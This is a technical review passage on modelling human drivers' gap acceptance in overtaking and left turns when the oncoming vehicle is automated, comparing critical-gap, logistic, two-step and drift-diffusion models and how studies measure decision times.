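# Modelling human drivers' gap acceptance when the oncoming vehicle is automated: what carries over from human-only models

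## The decision to go in front of an oncoming vehicle, and how automation may change it

Gap acceptance is a road user's decision whether to take an opening in another stream of traffic. Pedestrians make this decision at the kerb, and drivers make it at roundabouts, motorway slip roads and junctions. Drivers have to go in front of an oncoming vehicle in two cases: overtaking on a two-lane road, and turning left across oncoming traffic (in countries that drive on the right). Mistakes in either case can be fatal. In *Opportunities of advanced driver assistance systems towards overtaking*, Hegeman, Brookhuis and Hoogendoorn (2005) attributed about 26 of the roughly 1,000 annual deaths on Dutch roads to overtaking.

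Researchers have modelled this decision for decades, mostly with data from traffic in which people drove every vehicle. Some oncoming vehicles are now automated vehicles (AVs), which are driven by software. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) is one that a person drives or, in an experiment, one that the participant believes a person is driving. In *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023) wrote that it was unclear how models of a single driver's gap acceptance apply to encounters with AVs, and that early work on the problem had mostly studied low speeds.

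### Overtaking and turning left

The ego vehicle is the one whose driver has to decide, and the lead vehicle is the slow one in front of it. In an accelerating overtake, oncoming traffic prevents the driver from passing at once, so the driver slows to the lead vehicle's speed and follows it before passing. Hegeman and her co-authors filmed 48 overtakes from an instrumented car on a Dutch rural road. Only six were flying overtakes, in which the driver passes without slowing first.

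Once the last vehicle in the opposite lane has gone by, the driver moves left to see past the lead vehicle. If another vehicle is coming, the driver must judge whether there is room. A driver who accepts the gap crosses the centre line, accelerates past the lead vehicle and returns to the right-hand lane before the oncoming vehicle arrives, while one who rejects it steers back and waits. A driver who has doubts after pulling out can still brake and drop back behind the lead vehicle, though none of the 48 did. The whole manoeuvre took 7.8 seconds on average.

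Drivers do much of their preparation to overtake before the road is clear. Of the 26 drivers whose start Hegeman and colleagues could time, 21 touched the centre line less than a second after the last opposing vehicle had passed. In most of the filmed overtakes, no oncoming vehicle was in sight when the driver set off. The harder decision, whether to overtake with a vehicle already approaching, is therefore rarer on the road than in the laboratory, where experimenters create it on purpose. Sevenster, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Response times in drivers' gap acceptance decisions during overtaking*, sent a platoon of six cars down the opposite lane to hold the participant back, with one more vehicle behind the platoon. They also placed the lead vehicle 0.2 m left of its lane centre, so the participant had to swerve out to get a full view.

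The left turn is simpler. Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, had 16 participants drive through a simulated town and stop completely at the line before each turn. At that moment a car appeared across the junction, 90, 120 or 150 m away, and approached at a constant speed. The participant could go (turn in front of the car) or stay until it had passed. Participants went in 47% of the turns. The literature on both manoeuvres uses "go" and "stay" interchangeably with "accept" and "reject" the gap.

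### The gap and the time-to-arrival

According to TU Delft's textbook chapter *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, the driver estimates the space that the manoeuvre requires and the space available, and goes if the available space is large enough. The chapter deliberately leaves "space" vague, since it can mean metres or seconds. Sevenster et al. define the gap as a distance along the road, whereas Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, include both distance and time. From here on, "gap" means the distance or the time between the ego vehicle and the oncoming vehicle when the driver decides.

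To turn metres into seconds one needs the speeds. Time-to-arrival (TTA) is the time until the two vehicles meet or, in a left turn, until the oncoming one reaches the crossing point, if nobody changes speed:

TTA = distance ÷ (ego vehicle's speed + oncoming vehicle's speed)

Suppose the two vehicles are 280 m apart, with the ego vehicle travelling at 13.8 m/s (about 50 km/h) and the oncoming one at 14.2 m/s. They close at 28 m/s, so the TTA is 10 seconds. If the oncoming vehicle instead travels at 32.9 m/s (118 km/h), the TTA drops to 6 seconds. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) used this distance and these TTAs in an overtaking experiment. The simulator calculated the oncoming vehicle's speed from the chosen distance and TTA and the participant's own speed.

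A driver at the roadside has no such formula. In the two cases above, the oncoming vehicles start at the same distance, so the driver can tell them apart only by speed. According to the Delft textbook, drivers estimate distance fairly accurately but can hardly estimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle at all. Hegeman and her co-authors agree about speed but consider people poor judges of distance too. According to the textbook, drivers instead assume a speed based on the character of the road, their experience and the type of vehicle, and combine it with the distance they see.

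This is a smaller problem in a left turn from a standstill. The ego vehicle's speed is zero, so TTA depends only on the other vehicle, which is usually close. TU Delft puts the critical gap for a left turn, the gap at which a driver is equally likely to go and to wait, at around 5 seconds. For overtaking, it gives an acceptable headway of around 20 seconds, which at 90 km/h puts the oncoming vehicle 500 m away. (The two figures are not quite on the same scale. The headway counts only the oncoming vehicle's speed, and if the ego vehicle is also doing 90 km/h the two will meet in 10 seconds.)

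The driver's own speed makes overtaking harder in other ways too. At a closing speed of 28 m/s, a decision that takes one to three seconds, the usual range in overtaking, uses up 28 to 84 m. TTA also does not account for the driver speeding up after deciding. If the ego vehicle were travelling at 80 km/h from the start, the 280 m gap in the example would close in 7.7 seconds, about the average duration of an overtake in the Dutch recordings, instead of 10. The actual time lies between the two, depending on how hard the driver accelerates.

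High speed also makes changes in the other vehicle's motion harder to see. If an oncoming vehicle approaching a stationary, left-turning driver at 14.5 m/s slows by 4 m/s, the TTA at that moment becomes 38% longer. In the overtaking example, the same braking reduces the closing speed from 28 to 24 m/s, and the TTA grows by only 17%. The braking is therefore a weaker cue to the overtaking driver, who also sees it from several times as far away.

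### Motion and belief

An AV may differ from an HDV in how it moves. Human drivers also vary their speed, but an AV's speed is a design choice, and its designers can use it to communicate with other drivers. Traffic researchers call this implicit communication, as opposed to explicit communication such as a hand gesture or a display on the outside of the vehicle. Mohammad and colleagues (2023) classed 16 of 20 overtaking subtasks as interactive. Eight of those involved implicit communication and four involved explicit communication.

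Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, applied the idea to the left turn. Their AV had the right of way, but a driver waiting to turn may pull out anyway. When the AV cannot tell whether this will happen, a small early change of speed might reduce the risk. Among other things, they tested a deceleration nudge, in which the AV slows briefly and then returns to its original speed. This delays the AV only slightly, but they acknowledge that it is ambiguous, because the AV seems to yield and then takes its priority back.

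The other difference is in what the driver expects of the vehicle. Drivers who cannot see how fast a vehicle is approaching have to estimate its speed from other cues, including the type of vehicle. A Canadian study of left turns, summarised in the Delft textbook, found that drivers wanted the largest gap in front of a motorbike, followed by a truck, a car and a bicycle. Automation could be another such cue. Someone who expects software to keep to the speed limit and brake in time might accept a smaller gap in front of an AV, and someone who distrusts it might want a larger one, even if the AV moves exactly as a human-driven vehicle would.

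On a real road these differences occur together. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) used recordings released by the automated-driving company Waymo to compare 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of an AV with 3,172 in which the vehicle behind was an HDV. These are lane changes in traffic flowing the same way, a different manoeuvre from going in front of an oncoming vehicle, but they are real behaviour. However, as the Delft textbook notes of accepted gaps in general, the size of the gaps people accept depends on the gaps they are offered. If AVs leave more room in front of them than human drivers do, people will cut into larger gaps in front of AVs even if they have no particular view of automation.

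A simulator experiment can separate the effect of an oncoming vehicle's motion from the effect of the driver's belief about who or what controls it. Mohammad and colleagues did this in their 2024 overtaking experiment with a "reverse Wizard-of-Oz" arrangement, in which participants are led to believe that a person is controlling a vehicle driven by software. Thirty participants drove one session against vehicles they knew to be automated, which had an empty driver's seat and a laser sensor on the roof. In the other session, the oncoming vehicle had an animated driver, and the experimenter sat nearby pretending to steer it with disconnected equipment. Software drove the oncoming vehicle with the same set of speed profiles in both sessions, so a difference between sessions would suggest an effect of belief, and a difference between speed profiles an effect of motion. In the left-turn experiment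 with nudges, Zgonnikov, Beckers and their colleagues told participants that every oncoming vehicle was fully autonomous, so that experiment can only test the effect of motion.

### A scripted vehicle in a simulator

In most of these experiments the "AV" is a simulated car that follows a preset speed profile and does not react to the participant. If the profile includes two seconds of braking, the car brakes for two seconds whether the participant has already pulled out, is still hesitating or has gone back behind the lead vehicle.

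Scripting the oncoming vehicle ensures that every participant meets the same vehicle doing the same thing, so the experimenters know what caused a change in behaviour. Zgonnikov and colleagues contrast such work with the engineering of interaction-aware controllers, software that predicts what a nearby person will do and plans the AV's motion around the prediction. Engineers have tried a few of these controllers with people, but mostly to show that they work. The scripted experiments show how drivers respond to a given movement by an oncoming vehicle, but not what happens when the vehicle responds in turn.

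A simulator lets researchers control conditions, measure nearly everything and study situations too dangerous for a road. But according to the Delft textbook, participants may never quite forget that the danger is not real. In the 2024 overtaking experiment, the researchers discarded 19 of some 3,600 trials because a collision made it impossible to tell what the driver had decided. That is a much higher collision rate than on real roads. The results are probably a safer guide to which conditions make drivers more or less willing to go than to how many would go.

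### What could carry over

A gap acceptance model has three parts that can fail separately, so we need to ask whether each one still works for AVs. The variables are the quantities that go into the model, such as distance, TTA and the driver's own speed. The structure is the rule that turns those quantities into a decision. The fitted values are the numbers that researchers estimate from a particular set of drivers in a particular situation.

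Choosing the model's variables is difficult because many human-only experiments kept the oncoming vehicle at a constant speed, so their data cannot show whether drivers notice braking itself or only the longer TTA that results from it. If drivers' beliefs about the oncoming vehicle matter, the model also needs a variable for whether that vehicle is automated, which human-only models did not need.

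The structure of human-only models is more obviously in question. The simplest rule compares the gap at one instant with the critical gap, so it cannot account for anything the oncoming vehicle does while the driver is still deciding. A drift-diffusion model can, because it represents the decision as noisy evidence that builds up over time until it reaches a limit. According to the 2023 paper on overtaking, a model for meetings with AVs should handle changing motion, reproduce the driver's response time, and leave room for influences such as age or road layout. Of the five families of model reviewed there, only the cognitive ones, which include the drift-diffusion model, met both of the first two requirements directly. Logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes, met neither. These requirements concern what a model can represent, however, and if drivers cannot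 see a change of speed at 280 m, a rule that ignores it may predict their choices just as well.

Fitted values are the part of a human-only model least likely to carry over, since they vary even when everyone on the road is human. In the Canadian left-turn study, a vehicle waiting behind the driver shortened the accepted gap by 0.2 seconds, and women accepted gaps half a second longer than men did. A different value for AVs would not be very surprising, and the rest of the model could still hold.

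However, the parts are not always easy to tell apart by observing drivers. Suppose drivers judge by distance and assume a typical speed, and want 500 m before overtaking on a road where oncoming cars travel at 90 km/h. Researchers who measure the gap as the oncoming vehicle's headway will record 20 seconds. If the oncoming vehicles are instead AVs travelling at 70 km/h, drivers who still want 500 m will appear to demand almost 26 seconds. They will seem to have become wary of automation, although only the speed of the traffic has changed.

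## Critical-gap and probability-of-overtaking models

The simplest gap acceptance models contain little more than a critical gap, which nobody can observe. A roadside observer sees only which gaps a driver rejected and which one the driver accepted.

### Estimating the critical gap

In an example from TU Delft's textbook, a driver rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19. If the driver is consistent, the critical gap lies between 12 and 19 seconds. The other rejections add no information, since a consistent driver who rejects 12 seconds would also reject any shorter gap.

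To get from such intervals to a number, researchers assume that critical gaps follow some distribution across drivers, and then look for the version of it that makes the observed intervals most likely. This is maximum-likelihood estimation. One suitable distribution is the logit distribution, in which the share of drivers with a critical gap below g seconds is

F(g) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(c₁ − c₂ × g))

The median critical gap is c₁ ÷ c₂, and a larger c₂ means drivers' critical gaps vary less. The probability that a driver's critical gap lies between the longest rejected gap and the accepted one is F at the accepted gap minus F at the rejected gap. With c₂ = 0.5 and a median of 15 seconds, the probability that the example driver's critical gap lies between 12 and 19 seconds is 70%. If the median is 20 seconds, the probability is only 36%, so 15 is the better guess. For many drivers, researchers multiply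 the probabilities and choose the c₁ and c₂ that make the product largest.

The 1985 edition of the American *Highway Capacity Manual* defined the critical gap as the median of the gaps that drivers accept. This is easier to calculate but gives a biased estimate, as an example in the textbook shows. Suppose critical gaps are spread evenly between 7 and 13 seconds, so that the median is 10, and the gaps in traffic are spread evenly between 5 and 15 seconds. The median accepted gap is then about 12 seconds, because every driver accepts the longest gaps and few accept the short ones.

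Maximum likelihood has a weakness too, because it assumes that each driver's critical gap is fixed. A driver who rejects a 14-second gap and then accepts an 11-second one violates this assumption, and the formula returns a negative probability. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty, 2025) traces how researchers have dealt with variation in critical gaps. Raff and Hart (1950) used one critical gap for everybody. Others gave each driver their own constant critical gap, as the textbook does. Daganzo (1981) also let a driver's critical gap vary between occasions, but could not estimate the model's parameters and suspected that nobody could.

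Sharma and her co-authors put the variation somewhere else, in the driver's perception of the gap:

perceived gap = (α × exp(−g ÷ k) + β) × g × ε

Here g is the measured gap in seconds, the bracket describes people's systematic tendency to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, and ε is a random error that averages 1. The driver goes if the perceived gap exceeds the critical gap. Because ε varies, the same measured gap will sometimes lead to "go" and sometimes to "stay", even if the critical gap never changes.

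In this model, drivers' choices determine the critical gap only as a ratio to β, because doubling the critical gap together with α and β leaves every prediction unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a driver who demands a long gap from one who sees gaps as shorter than they are. If drivers accept smaller gaps in front of AVs, a record of accepted and rejected gaps will not show whether they have become bolder or the gaps look longer to them.

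Other influences on the critical gap can be measured, though the results do not always agree. Sharma and her co-authors filmed drivers turning right at two junctions in India, where traffic keeps left, so the turn is equivalent to the left turn discussed here. Critical gaps were longer when the oncoming vehicle was a truck. They were also much longer for drivers who had just arrived than for those who had stopped, and further waiting after stopping shortened them only slowly. In the Canadian left-turn study in the Delft textbook, however, accepted gaps grew during the first 30 seconds of waiting at the front of the queue and then shrank.

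### Wanting to overtake and accepting the gap

A driver who waits at a junction certainly wants to cross. A driver who stays behind a slow lead vehicle may simply be content there. Farah, Bekhor and colleagues (2009), in *A passing gap acceptance model for two-lane rural highways*, used simulator data and a questionnaire on driving style to explain whether drivers overtook. Traffic variables mattered most, followed by the road's geometry and the driver's characteristics. Farah and Toledo (2010), in *Passing behavior on two-lane highways*, then split the decision in two:

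P(overtake) = P(wants to overtake) × P(accepts the gap)

The last term is the probability that the driver's critical gap is smaller than the gap on offer.

Modelling the desire to overtake separately from gap acceptance changes how a refusal is interpreted. Suppose a quarter of drivers want to overtake, and 80% of those would accept a gap of 25 seconds, so only 20% of all drivers will use it. A one-step model would put the critical gap well above 25 seconds, although nearly all the drivers who stayed behind did not want to overtake. Farah and Toledo found that including the desire to overtake significantly improved their model.

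Their data came from 100 drivers in a simulator. *When Do Drivers Abort an Overtaking Maneuver on Two-Lane Rural Roads?* (Farah, 2016) describes 16 scenarios, which combined two settings each of road curvature, oncoming gaps, lead-vehicle speed and oncoming speed. Each participant drove four of them. Oncoming gaps averaged 10.3 seconds in half of the scenarios and 18 seconds in the other half. *Drivers’ passing behaviour on two-lane highways* (Toledo and Farah) reports that drivers met 14,654 gaps and overtook in 696 of them, or 4.7%. Many of the gaps were too short for almost anyone to overtake, so the low percentage doesn't measure how few drivers wanted to.

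The desire to overtake rose with the difference between the driver's preferred speed and the lead vehicle's speed, and was higher when the driver was following closely. It also rose slightly as the experiment went on, which Toledo and Farah suspect was because participants were impatient to finish.

Critical gaps were larger when the ego vehicle was slower, the lead vehicle was faster or a truck, and the road had tighter curves. Younger drivers had smaller critical gaps than older ones, but men and women did not differ significantly. Both parts of the model also included a driver-specific term, which had opposite effects in the two parts, so drivers who were more eager to overtake also accepted smaller gaps. Toledo and Farah interpret this as reflecting aggressiveness and skill. It also means that drivers who reach the gap decision are bolder than average, so their critical gap would be too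 small for the whole population.

The effect of the oncoming vehicle's speed is the most relevant to AVs and the easiest to misread. As it increased, critical gaps became shorter in seconds but longer in metres. Toledo and Farah measured the gap as the time between successive oncoming vehicles when the first meets the ego vehicle. Measured this way, drivers who judge only by distance seem to demand a longer gap in seconds in front of a slower vehicle, as the previous section showed. So does a driver who judges TTA perfectly and always wants 12 seconds. At 80 km/h, this driver needs about 567 m (a headway of 22.7 seconds) in front of a vehicle coming at 90 km/h, and 500 m (25.7 seconds) in front of one coming at 70 km/h.

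So the gaps in seconds alone do not show whether drivers noticed the oncoming vehicle's speed. The gaps in metres are more informative, because a driver who judged only by distance would want the same distance at any speed. The participants wanted a longer distance in front of faster vehicles, so they must have allowed for speed to some extent. This does not fit well with the textbook's view that drivers can hardly estimate speed.

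A gap in seconds can be defined in several ways, and the definition affects every estimate. The Delft textbook defines it as the time between the lead vehicle meeting one oncoming vehicle and meeting the next. By that definition, a 20-second headway between oncoming vehicles travelling at 90 km/h is a gap of only 12 seconds if the lead vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h. *Alternative definitions of passing critical gaps* compares three two-step models because of this problem. A study that applies another study's critical gap to AVs has to state how that gap was defined.

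Llorca, Moreno and colleagues (2015) extended the two-step structure to real roads in *Development of a new microscopic passing maneuver model for two-lane rural roads*. They recorded 1,752 overtakes in Spain and built a model for traffic simulation. In the model, drivers whose preferred speed is far above the lead vehicle's want to overtake immediately, while those with a smaller difference want to overtake only after following for some time. They also added a third step, execution, in which a driver who has accepted a gap can still abandon the overtake.

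### From a gap and a speed to a probability

Logistic regression does without a separate critical gap. It multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results to get the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of going divided by the probability of staying. From a simulator experiment on overtaking, Sevenster and colleagues estimated:

log-odds = −17.478 + 0.0475 × distance in m + 0.8373 × ego speed in m/s

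P(overtake) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−log-odds))

For a driver at 10 m/s with the oncoming vehicle 160 m away, the log-odds are −17.478 + 7.6 + 8.373 = −1.505, which gives a probability of 18%. The critical gap is the distance at which the log-odds are zero and the probability is 50%.

| Ego speed | P(overtake) at 160 m | P(overtake) at 220 m | Critical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 18% | 79% | 192 m |
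| 11 m/s | 34% | 90% | 174 m |

Each extra metre per second shortens the critical gap by 17.6 m. The change from "stay" to "go" is gradual. At 10 m/s, the probability of overtaking rises from 10% at about 145 m to 90% at about 238 m.

These figures describe a typical participant. Sevenster and colleagues gave each driver a separate constant but the same two coefficients, so one driver's critical gap can be longer than another's, but both trade distance against speed at the same rate. The remaining variation is each driver's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. They could separate this inconsistency from differences between drivers because each participant made dozens of decisions.

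The equation is reliable only near the conditions it was fitted to. Participants met two distances, 160 and 220 m, so the linear relationship between them is an assumption. The coefficients imply an average speed of about 10 m/s, with most decisions within 3 m/s of that. At 21 m/s (75 km/h), which was below the speed limit in the experiment, the equation gives a critical gap of zero.

The equation also has no term for the oncoming vehicle's speed. In the previous section's overtaking example, an oncoming vehicle 280 m away was either 6 or 10 seconds from a driver travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the equation gives a probability of more than 99.9% in both cases. The usual conversion from distance to seconds doesn't work for the 192 m either, because the oncoming car in this experiment stood still for 1.2 seconds and then accelerated at about 4 m/s². By the TTA formula, a driver at 10 m/s would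 have had 19 seconds at first, but if the car kept accelerating at that rate, the two would have met after about 8.5 seconds.

The coefficient for the driver's own speed, 17.6 m per metre per second, may also partly reflect intention. Speeds already differed somewhat between accepted and rejected gaps at the start of the measured decision, and drivers who accepted went on accelerating while they decided. Some of them may have been going faster because they were already inclined to overtake. If so, it would be wrong to conclude that making a driver go faster shortens the critical gap by that amount. Rasch and Dozza (2022), in *Modeling Drivers’ Strategy When Overtaking Cyclists in the Presence of Oncoming Traffic*, left speed out of their model for a similar reason, since a driver who has decided to wait has often begun to brake.

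### What a single snapshot misses

The equation calculates one probability from the distance and speed at the start, so that probability stays the same if an oncoming AV brakes half a second later.

Taking the snapshot later does not solve this, because there is no obvious moment to choose. Under the conditions of that experiment, a driver who starts 220 m from the oncoming car and holds 10 m/s is 210 m away after one second and about 184 m away after three, so the gap falls from well above the critical 192 m to below it. The danger therefore depends on whether the driver responds after one second or three, but the model does not distinguish between the two.

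Drivers also aborted 116 (17.3%) of the 670 overtakes that Farah analysed after moving completely into the opposite lane. In field studies, drivers aborted between 0.8% and 7% of overtakes. Farah gives several possible reasons for the difference, including that people take more risks in a simulator. Farah's analysis draws on the same experiment as the two-step model, but the data may not be identical, because the accounts give different numbers of completed overtakes (554 and 696) and slightly different numbers of men and women.

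A model with only two outcomes, acceptance and rejection, handles aborted overtakes poorly. Farah treats an aborted overtake as a gap that the driver accepted and then gave up. Sevenster and colleagues' method counts it as a rejection, because the driver ends up behind the oncoming vehicle. More than half of Farah's aborting drivers returned to their lane less than three seconds before they would have met the oncoming vehicle, so aborted overtakes are among the most dangerous cases.

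Farah also fitted a logistic model to the aborted and completed overtakes. The odds of completing rose by about 4% for each extra second of gap and fell by about 9% for each extra metre per second of lead-vehicle speed. Each extra metre per second therefore cancelled out 2.6 seconds of gap. The model again mostly uses conditions at the start of the manoeuvre. If an oncoming AV slowed down after the driver had pulled out, the driver might well complete an overtake that the model predicted they would abort.

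### Requirements for a model of overtaking in front of an AV

In 2023, Mohammad and colleagues classified 16 of the 20 sub-tasks in Hegeman's analysis of overtaking as interactive. They used an existing framework of seven kinds of interactive behaviour, of which three concern moving, three perceiving and one showing appreciation. From this classification and earlier experiments, they concluded that a better model has to account for changes in the AV's motion, describe the driver's response time and allow for other influences.

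The count of 16 loosely supports the requirement about motion, but not the others. The case for including response time is that drivers take one to three seconds to decide, which is long enough for the situation to change. Studies such as Farah and Toledo's support including the other influences. Mohammad and colleagues also point out that they sorted only the ego driver's behaviour, although an interaction has at least two sides.

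The requirement about motion assumes, as they acknowledge, that drivers can see the change. Farah cites several studies in which people could not judge time to collision until the vehicle's image was growing by at least 0.003 radians per second. In overtaking, the image of a 1.8 m wide car closing at 28 m/s from 280 m away grows at about 0.0006 radians per second, a fifth of that threshold. In a left turn, the image of the same car approaching at 14.5 m/s from 90 m away grows at 0.0032. Drivers may have other cues, such as the car's movement past trees and road markings, and Farah and Toledo's participants did respond to oncoming speed. Even so, an AV's braking could be easy to see for a driver turning left and almost impossible to see for one about to overtake.

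Mohammad and colleagues scored five classes of model against the requirements:

| Class of model | Changing motion | Response time | Other influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | no | no | no |
| Agent-based (game-theoretic) | yes | indirectly | indirectly |
| Cognitive | yes | yes | indirectly |
| Logistic regression | no | no | yes |
| Machine learning | indirectly | no | yes |

They concluded that the agent-based and cognitive classes were promising, and chose a cognitive one, the drift-diffusion model, for their own work.

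### Whether the scores are fair

The three noes in the row for algorithmic models are hard to defend. One of the two works they cite for them, *Modeling the decision-making in human driver overtaking* (Stefansson, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), models a driver who gets a noisy measurement of the oncoming vehicle five times a second. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements, combines these into a running estimate of distance and speed. The driver then compares the time needed to overtake with the time until the vehicles would meet. In the paper's example, gaining 24 m on the lead vehicle at 5 m/s takes 4.8 seconds, and an oncoming vehicle 550 m away, closing at 60 m/s, arrives after 9.2 seconds. The driver pulls out once the estimate makes it certain enough that there is time to overtake with a safety margin.

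This model produces a decision time. A driver who tolerates less risk waits for more glimpses, and takes longest to decide when the gap is only just sufficient. The model therefore merits a rating of at least "indirectly" for response time.

How well the model handles changes in the oncoming vehicle's speed is more debatable. The filter assumes that the vehicle holds its speed, and it gives each new glimpse less weight than the one before, so braking late in the decision would barely alter the estimate. Engineers routinely correct this by allowing for some random change in speed between measurements. That would be a small addition, but nobody has shown that it would match what people do. Stefansson and his co-authors had data from only two drivers, with 52 overtakes between them, and the drivers' decision times varied more than the model's when there was plenty of time.

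Rasch and Dozza fitted two logistic regression models, one for braking and one for steering out, to data from 18 drivers on a test track. The drivers approached a robot cyclist at 70 km/h while a robot car came the other way. These models continuously updated the probabilities of braking and steering out from the distances between the driver's car, the cyclist and the oncoming car. The models identified the choices of drivers left out of the fitting with 90% accuracy.

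This is a weaker rebuttal than it seems. The 90% refers to the moment when the driver began to steer out, by which time the choice was nearly visible anyway. The oncoming car accelerated to 40 km/h and never slowed to let anyone pass. Speed was not an input, so braking by an AV would register only through the distance it gradually added. The models show roughly when a driver is likely to act, but they give no distribution of response times to compare with data. A fairer score would be "indirectly" in both columns, though most logistic models of gap acceptance, including Sevenster and colleagues', do use a single snapshot.

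For machine learning, Mohammad and colleagues cited decision trees, support vector machines and a neural network that classified each gap as accepted or rejected but did not predict timing. Trajectory-prediction networks, which are common in automated driving, use a sequence of recent positions to predict a future path. That path includes the moment when the ego vehicle crosses the centre line, so the "no" for response time applies to the classifiers they cited and not to machine learning in general. However, trajectory-prediction networks learn from recorded traffic, which may include very few AVs that braked in front of an overtaking driver.

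The objections to game-theoretic models are partly fair. These models treat each road user as a player who chooses the best move given what the other is likely to do, and they need a payoff function that puts numbers on how much each player values time, safety and so on. Mohammad and colleagues object that such functions may not reflect how people decide. This is a real problem, because a function fitted to drivers who meet other people may not suit drivers who meet AVs. Their other objection is that the players have perfect knowledge of each other, but only some game-theoretic models assume this. Game theory has long covered players who are unsure what the other wants, which reasonably describes a driver facing an unfamiliar AV.

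The choice of requirements matters more than any single score. None of the three requires a model to represent the oncoming vehicle's response to the driver, which is what game-theoretic models are designed to do. On a real road, an AV may slow down because someone has pulled out, and the driver may be counting on it. If Mohammad and colleagues had required a model to cover both the driver and the AV, the agent-based class would have had the advantage, and the cognitive models of a single driver would have needed a second model for the AV. Experiments with scripted vehicles cannot show how much it matters to leave out the AV's response, because against such a vehicle a game-theoretic model reduces to a model of one person's choice.

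## Measuring how long the decision takes

Once a driver has committed to going or staying, the oncoming vehicle can no longer affect the choice. In their left-turn experiment with an AV, Zgonnikov and colleagues expected drivers to decide in about 0.6 seconds, so they had the AV start changing speed 0.25 seconds after it came into view. In one condition, it approached from 80 m away at 14.5 m/s and then braked at 4 m/s² for one second. A driver who commits after 0.6 seconds has seen 0.35 seconds of braking, and the TTA is half a second longer than it would be at constant speed. A driver who takes 1.25 seconds sees all of the braking, and the TTA is 1.8 seconds longer.

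The response time runs from when the oncoming vehicle becomes visible to when the driver's decision shows in behaviour. It includes some non-decision time, which the driver spends seeing the vehicle and moving a hand or foot. If the first driver's foot needs 0.2 seconds to reach the pedal, the driver actually decided after 0.4 seconds, when the braking had lengthened the TTA by only 0.2 seconds.

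Response times also help explain why a change of speed has no effect on drivers' choices. In the overtaking experiment of Mohammad and colleagues, the oncoming vehicle sometimes braked for two seconds and then took another two to regain its speed. If drivers choose the same way whether or not it brakes, they may have failed to see the braking, or they may have decided before the vehicle had slowed much. Their choices would be the same in both cases. If even the drivers who took three seconds to decide were unaffected, it is more likely that they failed to see the braking.

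### When deciding starts

In a typical laboratory task, timing starts when a picture appears on a screen, but on a road the oncoming vehicle may be in view long before the driver begins to think about the gap. In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that model traffic decisions as a build-up of evidence. They warn that researchers often have to infer when the decision began, and that different definitions of this starting point can lead to different conclusions.

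Experimenters get around this by controlling when the driver can first see the vehicle. In the left-turn experiment with the AV, a truck in front of the participant drove off to reveal the oncoming car. In overtaking, the lead vehicle can hide the oncoming one. Karimi and colleagues (2020) started timing when the last vehicle of an oncoming platoon passed the participant, but the lead vehicle may still block the view at that moment. Sevenster and colleagues calculated the line of sight instead. They started timing when the direction from the driver's seat to the oncoming vehicle's right front corner, the first part to emerge, lay further left than the direction to the lead vehicle's left rear corner.

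This assumes that the driver notices the vehicle immediately. Sevenster and her co-authors point out that drivers on real roads also check whether someone is overtaking them, and cannot watch the oncoming lane while they look in the mirror.

In *Now or never*, Zgonnikov, van Niekerk and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 24 participants watching videos from a car in a motorway merging lane, with a vehicle approaching in the side mirror. Participants typically looked at the road ahead first and then at the mirror. Those who more often looked at the mirror within the first 0.3 seconds also tended to decide sooner (the correlations were −0.53 and −0.65 for the two TTAs). A response time therefore probably includes some time before the driver has looked at the vehicle. If an AV brakes briefly during that time, the driver will miss some of the manoeuvre.

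### When deciding ends

Nobody can see a driver make up their mind, so researchers use the first visible sign of it. The three simulator studies of left turns and overtaking used five such signs:

| Sign that ends the clock | Decision | Trials without a usable time |
|---|---|---|
| First press of the accelerator | go (left turn) | 30% of "go" decisions |
| Button on the steering wheel | stay (left turn) | 11% of "stay" decisions |
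| Car's centre crosses the lane divider | go (overtaking) | none reported |
| Peak of the swerve, before the car returns to its lane | stay (overtaking) | 6% of all decisions |
| Acceleration reaches 3 m/s² | go (overtaking) | 75 trials with missing data |

Pressing the accelerator is the obvious sign that a waiting driver has decided to turn, but many participants were already pressing it while the truck was still pulling away, before they could see the AV. These were probably the drivers keenest to go, so excluding them distorts the choices as well as the times. Suppose drivers go in half of 100 trials. Excluding 30% of the "go" trials and 11% of the "stay" trials leaves 35 and 44.5, so drivers appear to go only 44% of the time. Zgonnikov and his co-authors analysed choices using the full set of trials, but they had to fit their models of choice and timing to the reduced set.

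A driver who decides to wait at a junction does nothing visible, so Zgonnikov and colleagues timed only "go" decisions in their earlier left-turn experiment. The button makes it possible to time "wait" decisions too, but pressing it isn't part of driving. Participants forgot to press it in some trials and may have pressed it late in others, since a driver who has decided to wait has no reason to hurry.

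In overtaking, a driver who rejects the gap has usually swerved out to look, and Sevenster and colleagues took the peak of that swerve as the end of the decision. The peak comes after the driver starts to steer back, because the car is still drifting left. If it is drifting at 0.5 m/s and the driver reduces this by 1 m/s every second, the delay is half a second. The method also counts aborted overtakes as rejections, which lengthens the measured times further because timing continues until the driver gives up. A driver who sees at once that the gap is too short may not swerve at all, so the trials with no measured time could include some of the fastest rejections.

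Timing the decision up to the moment the car crosses the lane divider could overestimate how long it takes, because the car needs time to move sideways after the driver has decided. It could also underestimate it, because a driver may cross the line to get a better view while still undecided. Gray and Regan (2005) used an earlier sign, the moment when the car had moved towards the divider by three times its normal side-to-side variation. Sevenster and her co-authors suggest trying such alternatives on the same data.

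Mohammad and colleagues chose the acceleration threshold because their participants, who were close behind a slow vehicle, generally did not accelerate while assessing the gap. However, 3 m/s² is fairly hard acceleration, adding almost 11 km/h every second, so a driver who pulls out gently will seem to have decided later than one who accelerates hard. Mohammad and colleagues also discarded 225 response times shorter than 0.5 seconds as unrealistic, and 29 longer than four seconds. These exclusions and the missing data removed almost 10% of the trials. The short times may include drivers who had made up their minds before they saw the vehicle, and whom a change of speed therefore could not influence.

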